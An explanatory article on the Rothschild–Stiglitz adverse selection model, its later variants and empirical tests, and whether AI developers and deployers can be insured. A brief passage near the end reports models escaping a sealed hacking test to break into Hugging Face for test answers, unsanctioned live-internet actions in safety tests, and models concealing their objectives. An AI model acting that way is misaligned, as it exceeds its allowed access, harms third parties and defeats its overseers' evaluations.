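# The Rothschild–Stiglitz Model of Adverse Selection and the Feasibility of Insuring AI Risk

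## What does the Rothschild–Stiglitz model show about insurance markets?

The Rothschild–Stiglitz model is a mathematical account of an insurance market in which buyers know how risky they are and insurers do not. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published it in 1976, and most later theory on hidden risk in insurance is an extension or a criticism of it. In the model, competition among insurers, which normally serves buyers well, leaves the safer buyers with too little cover, and under some conditions no stable set of policies exists.

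Most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average value, and this is why they buy insurance. A risk-averse person with wealth of 100 and a one-in-five chance of losing 75 has 85 on average, but would accept a certain sum somewhat below 85 to avoid the gamble. An insurer with many such customers pays out close to 15 per customer each year, so it can take on the risk for a premium of about 15. Autor (2016), in *The Market for Risk*, calls a premium actuarially fair when it equals expected claims, which are the probability of a claim times the amount the insurer would pay. An insurer that charges a fair premium breaks even before running costs.

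Two problems disrupt this arrangement, and people often confuse them. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to take more insurance at a given price when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) defines moral hazard as the reduced incentive to take care once the risk has passed to an insurer. The 1976 model concerns only adverse selection, because its buyers cannot change their chance of loss.

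The theory comes up in debates about AI liability insurance, which pays what the buyer owes others for harm the buyer caused. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring AI developers to carry it, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Trout argues that insurers could, in the right conditions, act as private regulators of the companies that train the most capable models. Both ideas face a problem if insurers cannot tell careful developers from reckless ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that whether an AI insurance market thrives or fails depends partly on whether insurers select risks profitably or suffer adverse selection, but Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) holds that compulsory cover would eliminate adverse selection. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from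 AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Rothschild and Stiglitz to explain why insurers are withdrawing AI cover from ordinary business policies.

### The set-up

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, start with a buyer who has wealth W and will lose an amount d if an accident happens. An insurance contract consists of two numbers: a premium a, which the buyer pays whatever happens, and a payout b, which the buyer receives after an accident. The buyer therefore ends up with W − a if there is no accident and W − d − a + b if there is one. If p is the probability of an accident and U(x) measures how much the buyer values having wealth x, the contract is worth

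(1 − p) × U(W − a) + p × U(W − d − a + b)

to the buyer, who picks whichever contract on offer makes this number largest, or none. This is the buyer's expected utility. U rises ever more slowly as wealth grows, and Border (2018), in *Adverse selection in insurance markets*, a teaching note on the model, shows that this property is equivalent to risk aversion.

Insurers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit, which is a − p × b on one contract. This assumption relies on the law of large numbers, so Rothschild and Stiglitz restrict the model to risks that insurers can diversify. Anyone may enter the market, so some insurer will sell any contract that buyers want and that is expected to make a profit.

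Buyers are identical except for p, their probability of having an accident. Some are high-risk and some low-risk; each knows which, and insurers know only the proportions. Rothschild and Stiglitz call this a "bald assumption" and later soften it. For example, drivers who occasionally drink too much may know that drinking raises their risk of an accident, but not by how much. The analysis stays the same as long as people's estimates are right on average. The model therefore requires only that buyers know something about their own risk that insurers don't, and that this knowledge affects what they buy.

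A more questionable assumption is that each buyer holds only one contract, or equivalently that every insurer knows how much cover a customer has bought elsewhere. This lets insurers sell a fixed amount of cover at a fixed price, whereas sellers in most markets set a price and let customers buy as much as they like. Rothschild and Stiglitz defend the assumption by pointing to real policies that lapse if the buyer holds another, or that pay only for losses not otherwise insured. Stiglitz has since become much more critical of it. In *Equilibrium in a Competitive Insurance Market Under Adverse Selection with Endogenous Information*, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2017) call the information it requires unrealistic and show that the 1976 equilibrium no longer holds once insurers or buyers can hide some purchases.

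A set of contracts is an equilibrium if, when buyers choose the contracts that suit them best, no contract in the set loses money on average and any contract added to it would. Each insurer assumes that its competitors' offers will stay fixed when it considers a new contract.

Suppose utility U is the square root of wealth, initial wealth W is 100, and an accident causes a loss d of 75. Low-risk buyers have an accident with probability 0.2 and high-risk buyers with probability 0.4. Without insurance, a low-risk buyer's expected utility is 0.8 × √100 + 0.2 × √25 = 9, the same as from a certain wealth of 81, since √81 = 9. A high-risk buyer's expected utility is 0.6 × √100 + 0.4 × √25 = 8, the same as from a certain wealth of 64.

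### Why everyone cannot share one policy

If all buyers have the same risk, free entry drives profit to zero, so the premium must be fair. Among contracts with a fair premium, a risk-averse buyer prefers full cover, because partial cover leaves the buyer with some risk and no higher average wealth. A market of low-risk buyers would therefore settle on full cover for 15, leaving each with 85 for certain, and a market of high-risk buyers on full cover for 30, leaving each with 70. A mixed market would offer the same two contracts if insurers could tell the two types of buyer apart.

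Insurers cannot tell high-risk buyers from low-risk ones. If an insurer offers full cover for 15, every high-risk buyer will take it, and the insurer will collect 15 from people whose claims average 30.

The obvious solution is a pooling contract, a single policy that both groups buy at an average price. Suppose a tenth of buyers are high-risk. The average accident probability is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22, so full cover costs insurers 16.50 per customer on average. At that price everyone ends up with 83.50, which both groups prefer to going uninsured.

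Now a rival offers 60 of cover for a premium of 12.50. A low-risk buyer who switches has 87.50 without an accident and 72.50 with one, which they value as much as having 84.39 for certain, so low-risk buyers switch. High-risk buyers value the same policy at only 81.33 and stay with the original insurer. The rival expects to pay out 0.2 × 60 = 12 on each policy, for a profit of 0.50. The original insurer now has only high-risk customers and loses an average of 13.50 on each.

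This would work against any pooling contract, because low-risk buyers mind a cut in cover less than high-risk buyers do. Starting from full cover, a low-risk buyer will give up as much as 4 units of wealth after an accident for 1 extra unit without one, since having no accident is four times as likely as having one. A high-risk buyer will give up only 1.5. Under the rival's policy, buyers give up 2.75 for each extra unit (11 units less after an accident, 4 more without), so only low-risk buyers accept. Economists draw these rates of exchange as the slopes of indifference curves, which join contracts that a buyer likes equally. At every contract, the high-risk slope is the same fraction of the low-risk one (0.375 in this example). The two groups' curves therefore cross at any pooling contract, and a rival can offer a nearby contract with slightly less cover that only low-risk buyers prefer.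 The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, calls this cream-skimming.

### The only candidate left

Because pooling is ruled out, any equilibrium must consist of separating contracts, where each group picks a different policy and so reveals its risk level. Each policy must break even on the group that buys it. If the low-risk policy made a profit to cover losses on the high-risk one, a rival could take the low-risk customers by charging them slightly less.

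For high-risk buyers, competition produces what they would get in a market of their own: full cover for 30. The low-risk policy is harder. It has to carry a premium of 0.2 for each unit of cover, which is half the fair price for a high-risk buyer, and yet high-risk buyers must not want it. The only way to keep them out is to limit the cover. The best policy that low-risk buyers can get is the one at which high-risk buyers are just indifferent between it and their own:

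0.6 × √(100 − 0.2b) + 0.4 × √(25 + 0.8b) = √70

The solution is b = 16.21, at a premium of 3.24. A high-risk buyer with this policy would have 96.76 without an accident and 37.97 with one. The square roots are 9.837 and 6.162, and 0.6 × 9.837 + 0.4 × 6.162 = 8.367, which is √70. Low-risk buyers can therefore insure about 22% of their loss and must bear the other 59 units, in effect a very large deductible. The only obstacle to offering them more cover is that high-risk buyers would want it too.

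The example also shows why the rule of one contract per buyer matters. A high-risk buyer who could secretly buy four of these small policies from four insurers would pay 13 for 65 units of cover, when the fair premium at their level of risk is 26.

### Who pays for the hidden information

| Each position as a certain sum | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 81 | 64 |
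| Separating contracts | 82.84 | 70 |
| Insurers can see each buyer's risk | 85 | 70 |

Full cover at a fair premium would be worth 4 units to a low-risk buyer, but partial cover is worth only 1.84. Nobody gains the missing 2.16, since insurers break even in both cases and high-risk buyers have 70 whether or not low-risk buyers are in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz call this harm "completely dissipative" because the presence of high-risk buyers hurts low-risk buyers without benefiting the high-risk ones. If high-risk buyers admitted their risk, they would lose nothing and low-risk buyers would be better off. But high-risk buyers have no reason to admit it, because an individual who can pass for low-risk pays less.

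Under the separating contracts, low-risk buyers pay a fair price for their cover but can't buy as much as they want at that price. They don't subsidise high-risk buyers, so the usual complaint about insurance, that the careful subsidise the careless, doesn't apply here.

### When the separating contracts fail too

The separating contracts do not depend on how many high-risk buyers there are, a point Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra (2023) stress in their survey, *Adverse Selection in Insurance*. As a result, one high-risk buyer in a thousand is enough to limit everyone else to 22% cover, even though covering that person at the common price would cost the others almost nothing.

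If insurers sell the separating contracts in the earlier market, where a tenth of buyers are high-risk, a new insurer can offer everyone full cover for 16.80. This leaves each buyer with 83.20. Low-risk buyers previously had the equivalent of 82.84 and high-risk buyers had 70, so everyone switches. The average payout is 16.50, so the new insurer makes 0.30 per customer. The separating contracts are therefore not an equilibrium. But the new policy is a pooling contract, so a rival offering 60 of cover for 12.50 can draw away its low-risk buyers, as before. Since the separating contracts were the only candidate, this market has no equilibrium.

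Rothschild and Stiglitz admit that they found no simple intuition for this, but they suggest that what an insurer learns from a customer's choice depends on which other policies are on offer. The skimming policy makes money only while the pooling policy still attracts the high-risk buyers. Once the pooling policy loses its low-risk customers and disappears, high-risk buyers switch to the skimming policy, its average payout rises to 13.20 against a premium of 12.50, and it loses money too. An insurer that assumes its competitors' offers are fixed does not anticipate this. Several later theorists changed that assumption to restore an equilibrium.

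In the example, the separating contracts are not an equilibrium when high-risk buyers make up less than 18.6% of the market, because low-risk buyers would prefer a pooling contract. At 18.6%, the best pooling contract for low-risk buyers (about 43 of cover for a premium of 10.26) is worth 82.84 to them, the same as their separating contract. Above that share, the pooling price is high enough that low-risk buyers prefer their separating contract.

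That figure assumes that a newcomer sells only one contract. Rothschild and Stiglitz report that they first thought this restriction was harmless, then found that it was not. In a market with 20% high-risk buyers, no single pooling contract can upset the separating ones, but an insurer could do so with a pair of contracts: full cover for 27, and 28 of cover for 6.40. High-risk buyers choose full cover, which is 3 cheaper than before. Low-risk buyers choose the smaller policy, which they value at 82.90, slightly more than their old one. For every hundred customers, the insurer loses 60 on the high-risk buyers and earns 64 on the others. This cross-subsidy works because cheaper full cover makes high-risk buyers less tempted by the low-risk policy, so the insurer can put more cover into that policy. Once insurers may sell such pairs, the separating contracts survive only if high-risk buyers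 make up at least 26.0% of the market. Below that share, the separating contracts are also inefficient even given what insurers know, because other contracts could make both groups better off. The subsidised pair cannot last either, because a rival will lure away the low-risk buyers who fund the subsidy.

When the 1976 Rothschild–Stiglitz model has an equilibrium, the riskiest buyers are fully insured, while coverage shrinks for low-risk buyers. When it has none, a newcomer can upset any set of policies, but the model does not predict that insurers will stop selling. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1997) wrote in *Competition and Insurance Twenty Years Later* that in insurance "competition can destroy the market rather than make it work better", but "destroy" is easy to read as a stronger claim than the model supports. According to CSIS, the core prediction of the 1970s theory is that "coverage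 shrinks or disappears entirely" when sellers cannot verify what buyers know. "Shrinks" is a fair description of the 1976 result for low-risk buyers, but "disappears" is closer to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which showed how a single market price can drive the good cars out and leave only the bad ones.

Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a market has no equilibrium when low-risk buyers would lose less by pooling with high-risk buyers than by separating from them. They lose little by pooling when there are few high-risk buyers to subsidise, or when the two risks are so close that each subsidy is small. If the high-risk probability in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a single pooling contract breaks the separating equilibrium whenever high-risk buyers are under about 37% of the market, roughly twice the earlier threshold. Low-risk buyers lose more by separating when they are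 strongly risk-averse, because partial cover then hurts them more. Infinitely risk-averse buyers always gain by pooling, and risk-neutral ones never do. Border gives one example with an equilibrium and one without, both using logarithmic utility, wealth of 10 and a loss of 7. The separating contracts hold when the loss probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 and 40% of buyers are high-risk. They fail when the probabilities are two-thirds and one-third and one buyer in eight is high-risk.

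So the model is least stable when bad risks are rare or only slightly worse than the rest, where one might have expected hidden information to matter least. Rothschild and Stiglitz add in a footnote that if accident probabilities vary continuously across buyers, an equilibrium never exists, because some buyers with nearly equal risks would always gain by pooling. They credit the proof to the economist John Riley and call the result "striking", since smoothing out differences between individuals usually helps an equilibrium to exist. Dionne and colleagues trace the failure to the riskiest buyers, to whom a new insurer can always profitably offer a slightly different contract. The 26% threshold in the example therefore depends on there being just two kinds of buyer, with a wide gap between their risks.

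## Does the market failure in the model occur in real insurance markets?

Insurers sell car, health and life policies every day, so hidden risk doesn't make insurance impossible, and the 1976 model doesn't imply that it should. Economists use "unravelling" for two different market failures. In one, the market has no equilibrium because a rival can profitably undercut any set of contracts on sale. In the other, the market has an equilibrium, but insurers sell nothing because they cannot profitably insure anybody. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, proves that the two failures cannot occur in the same market at the same time.

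### No equilibrium and no trade

The no-trade argument goes back to Akerlof's paper on used cars. Suppose insurers can sell only one kind of policy, at a price that covers average claims. The safest buyers find it too expensive and leave, average claims rise, the price goes up, and the next-safest buyers leave too. If the people still willing to buy always cost insurers more than they pay, this continues until nobody is left. Akerlof offered this as a reason why people over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. He wrote, in a passage that Dionne and colleagues quote, that "the average medical condition of insurance applicants deteriorates as the price level rises".

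But insurers aren't stuck with one policy. They can offer less cover for less money, which is how the separating contracts work. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, therefore asks when no contract at all, and no menu of contracts, could break even. It happens when no buyer would accept even a sliver of cover at a price that reflects the average risk of that buyer and everyone riskier. Let p be the buyer's own accident probability, P that average, and U′(x) the value of one more unit of wealth to someone who has x. There is no trade if, for every p below 1,

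p/(1 − p) × U′(W − d)/U′(W) ≤ P/(1 − P)

The left side is how much wealth the buyer would give up if no accident happens in order to have one more unit if one does. The right side is what that unit costs an insurer if all the riskier people buy it too.

The condition fails in the running example, where high-risk buyers have an accident probability of 0.4. They have nobody riskier to subsidise, so an insurer can always sell them full cover for 30. Suppose instead that high-risk buyers are certain to lose the 75. Insurance at a fair premium is useless to them, because the premium equals the payout. Low-risk buyers, whose probability is still 0.2, would pay at most a third of a unit for their first unit of cover. If a share s of all buyers is certain to lose, that unit costs an insurer 0.2 + 0.8s on average, which reaches a third when s is one-sixth.

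Above one-sixth, nobody buys insurance, and no new insurer can change that. Below one-sixth, low-risk buyers are willing to subsidise high-risk buyers by paying the pooled price, so the market cannot settle at no insurance. But any policy that covers low-risk buyers must include that subsidy, which lets a rival attract them away with another policy, so there is no equilibrium.

Hendren also shows that one of the two must occur if accident probabilities vary continuously over some range, or if some buyers are certain to have a loss. On this view, the stable separating contracts of 1976 are a "knife-edge" case. In theory, a market has no trade only if some buyers are almost certain to have a loss. This condition seems far-fetched, but it is unnecessary if every policy must attract more than a tiny fraction of buyers to be worth offering.

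### Applicants whom insurers refuse

Insurers refuse to cover some people at any price. The four largest US health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual coverage between 2007 and 2009. Similarly, 12–23% of 65-year-olds had conditions that ruled out long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar care. High risk alone doesn't explain this, since insurers could charge more. Fewer than a quarter of the people long-term care insurers would refuse enter a nursing home within five years, so there is still plenty of uncertainty to insure.

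Hendren tested whether hidden information explains the refusals. The US Health and Retirement Study asks older people to estimate their chances of entering a nursing home, becoming unable to work or dying, and records what happens later. Hendren used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify the people they would refuse, then checked how well people's estimates predicted the outcomes after controlling for the data insurers use. From this he estimated an implicit tax, which is the markup buyers would have to accept before any insurer could sell to them, given that riskier people would buy too.

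| Market | Implicit tax, refused applicants | Implicit tax, insurable applicants | Markup people might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% | Up to about 60% for most 65-year-olds |
| Disability | 66% | 7% | 46–109% |
| Life | 42% | 35% | About 37% |

None of the figures for insurable applicants is statistically different from zero. The case is strongest for long-term care, where the tax on refused applicants is well above what most people would pay. For disability, the tax is within the range of estimates of what people would pay, but Hendren argues that those estimates are probably too high. For life insurance, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and the 37% comes from assumed rather than measured preferences. Hendren's explanation is that there is one way to be healthy but many ways to be sick, so applicants with a diagnosis know a lot that the insurer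 can't check, such as whether their children will look after them.

This is evidence that trade can be absent in parts of a market while the market works for everyone else, but it isn't evidence of the 1976 Rothschild–Stiglitz result.

### How theorists restored an equilibrium

Markets without an equilibrium have been harder to find in practice. Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun (2022), in *Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition*, call the original results disquieting because "in reality equilibrium seemed to exist and often entailed pooling". Theorists have mostly responded by changing the model's assumptions about what insurers expect of each other or what they can observe.

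Charles Wilson assumed that insurers expect rivals to withdraw any policy that starts losing money. An insurer considering a policy that would draw low-risk buyers away from a pooling contract therefore expects the pooling contract to be withdrawn and its high-risk buyers to move to the new policy. In the running example with a tenth of buyers high-risk, everyone ends up with the pooling contract that low-risk buyers like best, about 56 of cover for a premium of 12.37. Rothschild and Stiglitz found this appealing but called it "a peculiar halfway house", because insurers in Wilson's model respond to a newcomer only by dropping policies, never by adding them. They also couldn't see why one firm among many competitors would consider such consequences, and thought the idea suited markets with only a few insurers.

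Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence kept Wilson's assumption but let each insurer sell a menu of policies in which low-risk buyers subsidize high-risk buyers. High-risk buyers get full cover for 20.74 instead of 30, and low-risk buyers get about 53 of cover for 11.69, roughly 1 more than the fair premium. Given what insurers know, no other break-even arrangement could make one group better off without hurting the other. But insurers must keep selling a policy that loses over 9 on every high-risk customer, when each would rather sell only the profitable one.

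John Riley assumed the opposite reaction, that rivals will add policies. An insurer considering a pooling contract expects a rival to lure away its low-risk buyers, so it doesn't offer one. The separating contracts therefore always stay in place, and low-risk buyers stay at 22% cover even when almost nobody is high-risk and both groups would prefer a pooling contract.

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin kept the 1976 model's assumptions about insurers' expectations but let insurers choose their offers at random, and an equilibrium then exists. Later work on this version predicts cross-subsidies between risk types and prices that differ between insurers, but Dionne and colleagues doubt that randomising has any clear economic meaning in insurance.

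In *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2017), insurers take prices as given instead of guessing how rivals will react, and every contract breaks even on the people who buy it. A contract stays off the market only if the first buyers attracted by a lower price would cost insurers at least as much as they paid. An equilibrium always exists, even when buyers differ in several hidden ways. With two risk types, the equilibrium again consists of the separating contracts, so low-risk buyers do no better than in Riley's equilibrium.

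The prediction is also sensitive to small changes in the mix of buyers. *Competitive Insurance Markets with Unbounded Cost* (Levy and Veiga, 2021) shows that adding a vanishingly small number of very costly buyers raises every price noticeably and reduces everyone's cover. In the two-type case, Azevedo and Gottlieb predict that low-risk buyers get no insurance if high-risk buyers are certain to have a loss, however few high-risk buyers there are.

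Kosenko and colleagues change what insurers can observe. Buyers may hold several policies, and both buyers and insurers decide what to reveal about them. In equilibrium, everyone buys Wilson's pooling contract, and high-risk buyers secretly top it up to full cover at a price that is fair for their own risk. An insurer can't attract only the low-risk buyers, because high-risk buyers can take its policy too and add to it elsewhere. Insurers must share enough information to stop people buying too much cover at the pooled price, but not so much that a newcomer can insist on being a customer's only insurer. In the model, each insurer therefore passes on its sales records only to firms that the customer hasn't named as insurers. This arrangement is very specific, and *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2019) finds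 no equilibrium if each firm either always discloses its sales or never does.

Applied to the running example, the models give these results, expressed as certain sums of wealth:

| | Low-risk buyer, 10% high-risk | High-risk buyer, 10% high-risk | Low-risk buyer, 30% high-risk | High-risk buyer, 30% high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 model | No equilibrium | No equilibrium | 82.84 | 70 |
| Wilson | 83.70 | 79.85 | 82.84 | 70 |
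| Miyazaki–Spence | 83.73 | 79.26 | 82.84 | 70 |
| Riley; Azevedo and Gottlieb | 82.84 | 70 | 82.84 | 70 |
| Kosenko and colleagues | 83.70 | 80.12 | 82.01 | 74.12 |

When high-risk buyers are rare, the models' results differ by less than 1 for low-risk buyers and about 10 for high-risk buyers. When high-risk buyers are common, only allowing secret purchases changes the result, and it leaves low-risk buyers worse off than the separating contracts do. According to Dionne and colleagues, economists have no agreed model of equilibrium in these markets, and small details of the assumed game can change the predicted equilibrium. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a given market pools its customers, separates them or does something in between.

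### Do people with more cover make more claims?

In most of these models, riskier buyers hold more cover. So among customers whom an insurer treats as identical, those with more cover should make more claims. Economists have tested this many times, but a positive result is hard to interpret because people with more cover may also take less care (moral hazard), which would produce the same pattern.

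Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, studied more than 6,000 novice drivers in France, using insurers' records from 1989. Every driver had to buy liability cover, and some also chose comprehensive cover. Chiappori and Salanié estimated one equation for whether a driver chose comprehensive cover and another for whether the driver had an accident. Both equations included the characteristics that insurers used to set prices. If drivers had known something relevant that their insurers didn't, the unexplained parts of the two equations should have been correlated, but Chiappori and Salanié found no correlation.

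But novice drivers may not know their own risk yet. Alma Cohen later found in Israeli data that drivers who chose a low deductible had more accidents, but only among those with at least three years' experience. The French result therefore doesn't show that car insurance in general is free of adverse selection.

A second reason for finding no correlation is that buyers differ in more than risk. The 1976 model assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Chiappori and colleagues, quoted by Azevedo and Gottlieb, call the empirical relevance of this assumption "dubious, to say the least". Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry showed how much such differences can matter in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), which followed older Americans for five years from 1995. On average, people gave themselves an 18% chance of entering a nursing home, and 16% did. Individual forecasts predicted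 who would enter one, even after accounting for what insurers knew, and people who thought their risk was high were more likely to have long-term care insurance. Yet people with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than those without it.

Finkelstein and McGarry attributed this to caution. People who wore seat belts and kept up with preventive health care were more likely to be insured and less likely to need a nursing home. Economists use the term advantageous selection when safer people buy more insurance because they worry more about losses. In long-term care insurance, it roughly cancelled out the adverse selection, so an ordinary correlation test would have missed the hidden information. In *A Simple Test of Private Information in the Insurance Markets*, Gan, Huang and Mayer proposed a test that allows for hidden differences in risk attitudes and applied it to the same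 market.

Hendren disputes this explanation. Using the same survey questions, he found that the forecasts were informative only among people whom insurers would refuse. If so, insurers' refusals, rather than cautious customers, prevent adverse selection among policyholders. But his estimates for insurable people are imprecise. The confidence interval for long-term care runs from zero to an implicit tax of 36%, so people who can buy insurance may also have some hidden information.

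Alma Cohen and Peter Siegelman's 2010 review, *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, found that the correlation between risk and cover appears in some markets and not in others. Annuities, which pay an income for life, are adversely selected because people in poor health tend not to buy them. Insurers still don't refuse annuity applicants, and Hendren suggests this is because hardly anyone knows they will live exceptionally long. Studies of life insurance, by contrast, have found little adverse selection among policyholders.

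Nearly all this evidence concerns individuals, but Marika Cabral, Can Cui and Michael Dworsky (2022) studied employers in *The Demand for Insurance and Rationale for a Mandate*. Texas, unlike nearly every other state, lets employers choose whether to buy workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. Using regulators' periodic updates to premiums, the researchers found that a 10% rise in premiums reduced coverage by about 3%. If selection were strongly adverse, the safer employers would leave when premiums rose, and average claims among the rest would climb. Cabral and colleagues combined their demand estimates with data on costs and concluded that adverse selection was not a compelling reason to make the insurance compulsory. However, workplace injuries are frequent, and insurers can use decades of claims to set prices.

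Cyber insurance is a newer market in which firms are the buyers, but no published study appears to have tested whether firms with more cyber cover later make more claims than similar firms with less.

Researchers therefore have to show adverse selection separately for each new kind of insurance. The correlation test needs thousands of policies with different amounts of cover and enough claims to compare, and it misses any selection that insurers have avoided by refusing whole groups of applicants. Hendren's method works even where insurers sell nothing, but it needs many potential buyers to forecast their own losses, and enough actual losses to compare with the forecasts. It allows for forecasts that are inaccurate or even dishonest.

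## Do AI developers and their insurers fit the model?

AI insurance is too new for either test, but its buyers and sellers can be compared with those in the 1976 model. The fit differs between two groups of buyers. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers are the much larger number of firms that build products on those models or use them in their own work.

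### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most insurance cover for AI losses is still unintended. Ordinary business policies that don't mention AI usually cover these losses anyway, which insurers call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Cristian Trout and co-authors, July 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI policies and would gain if firms bought separate AI cover.

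Insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies since January 1, 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions this year. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But insurers may not apply the exclusions they file, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

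CSIS also reproduces a table, based on work by the insurance broker Aon, that shows whether eight lines of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Coverage is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. These counts overstate the gap, because some of the exclusions are for risks that the line isn't meant to cover, such as a patent claim under an employment policy.

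A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Trout and co-authors estimate that the largest deployments will need coverage limits 10 to 100 times higher than current ones.

Moving AI risk into separate policies makes adverse selection more likely. When general liability insurance included AI cover, an insurer could infer nothing about a firm's AI risk from its decision to buy. A firm that seeks a separate AI policy may be doing so because it knows its AI risk is high.

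Frontier developers face claims far above these limits. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another source familiar with the policy told them the figure was much lower. CSIS repeats the $300 million figure without mentioning this dispute. All their sources agreed that the cover fell far short of potential losses from multibillion-dollar claims. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer it would own, but said it didn't have one.

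Anthropic has already had a loss on this scale. It agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October 26 prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity" to cover the harm (quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is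 poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of what insurance is available, since Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy.

Developers also pass some of their risk to deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model providers offer comparable terms. The main providers make an exception for copyright and other intellectual property claims, which they promise to defend customers against, but the deployer pays for most other harms.

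### Does the developer know more than the insurer?

Trout and co-authors argue that hidden information is a serious problem for AI agents. Two agents that give customers financial advice may look the same to an insurer, even if only one filters its output and has proper human oversight. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' frontier models. The results varied widely between models of similar capability and age, apparently because of differences in safeguards. But the experiment weakens their argument, since outsiders found the difference by testing the models.

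Insurers lack some information because they don't ask for it. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting" (quoted by CSIS). Questionnaires would help, although policyholders often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Insurers may also be wrong about the average customer, whereas insurers in the 1976 model know exactly what share of buyers is high-risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

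Developers' own models keep surprising them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

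If a developer and its insurer know equally little about the developer's risk, the insurer may charge heavily for the uncertainty, but that isn't adverse selection. But buyers in the 1976 model don't have to know their risk well. A developer could misjudge its own risk badly and still cause adverse selection, as long as it has private clues that affect how much cover it buys. It might have unpublished test results, records of near misses, or experience with models it hasn't released. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and saturated benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

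Nobody knows whether such clues lead riskier developers to buy more insurance. Safer developers might buy more instead. A developer whose staff worry about catastrophes might take more precautions and also want more cover, like the cautious people who bought long-term care insurance.

Outside tests reduce the developer's information advantage. An insurer can learn from the copyright experiment or the UK AI Security Institute's results without relying on the developer's word. Trout and co-authors point out that how much testers learn depends partly on how much access the developer gives them. Insurers also don't yet have the claims data to show how well failed tests predict insured losses.

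Tests of a model are less useful for insuring deployers. Two firms that use the same model have the same test results, so an insurer would still have to find out how their safeguards differ. In October 2024, the insurer AXA XL added generative AI cover for firms that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that use outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that insurers can more easily check a firm that controls its own model. Hidden information therefore seems a bigger obstacle to insuring deployers than to insuring the frontier developers whose models they use.

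### A handful of buyers

In the model, each insurer offers the same menu of contracts to many buyers it can't tell apart. Companies that deploy AI roughly fit this description, but frontier developers are few enough for an insurer to investigate each one and negotiate a separate price. A careful developer has a strong incentive to share evidence of its safeguards, and an insurer can treat a developer that refuses as high-risk.

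The model's assumption that each buyer holds only one contract is less of a problem for AI developers than for consumers. Large companies usually buy cover in layers from several insurers through a broker, and the insurers know about one another, so a developer would find it hard to buy extra policies in secret.

Free entry is more doubtful. New insurers have started serving deployers. Testudo launched its product in January 2026, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich told Criddle and Harris in 2025 that "we don't yet have enough capacity" for frontier developers. When capacity is scarce, insurers can charge more than a fair premium, and a developer may have little cover because nobody will sell it more.

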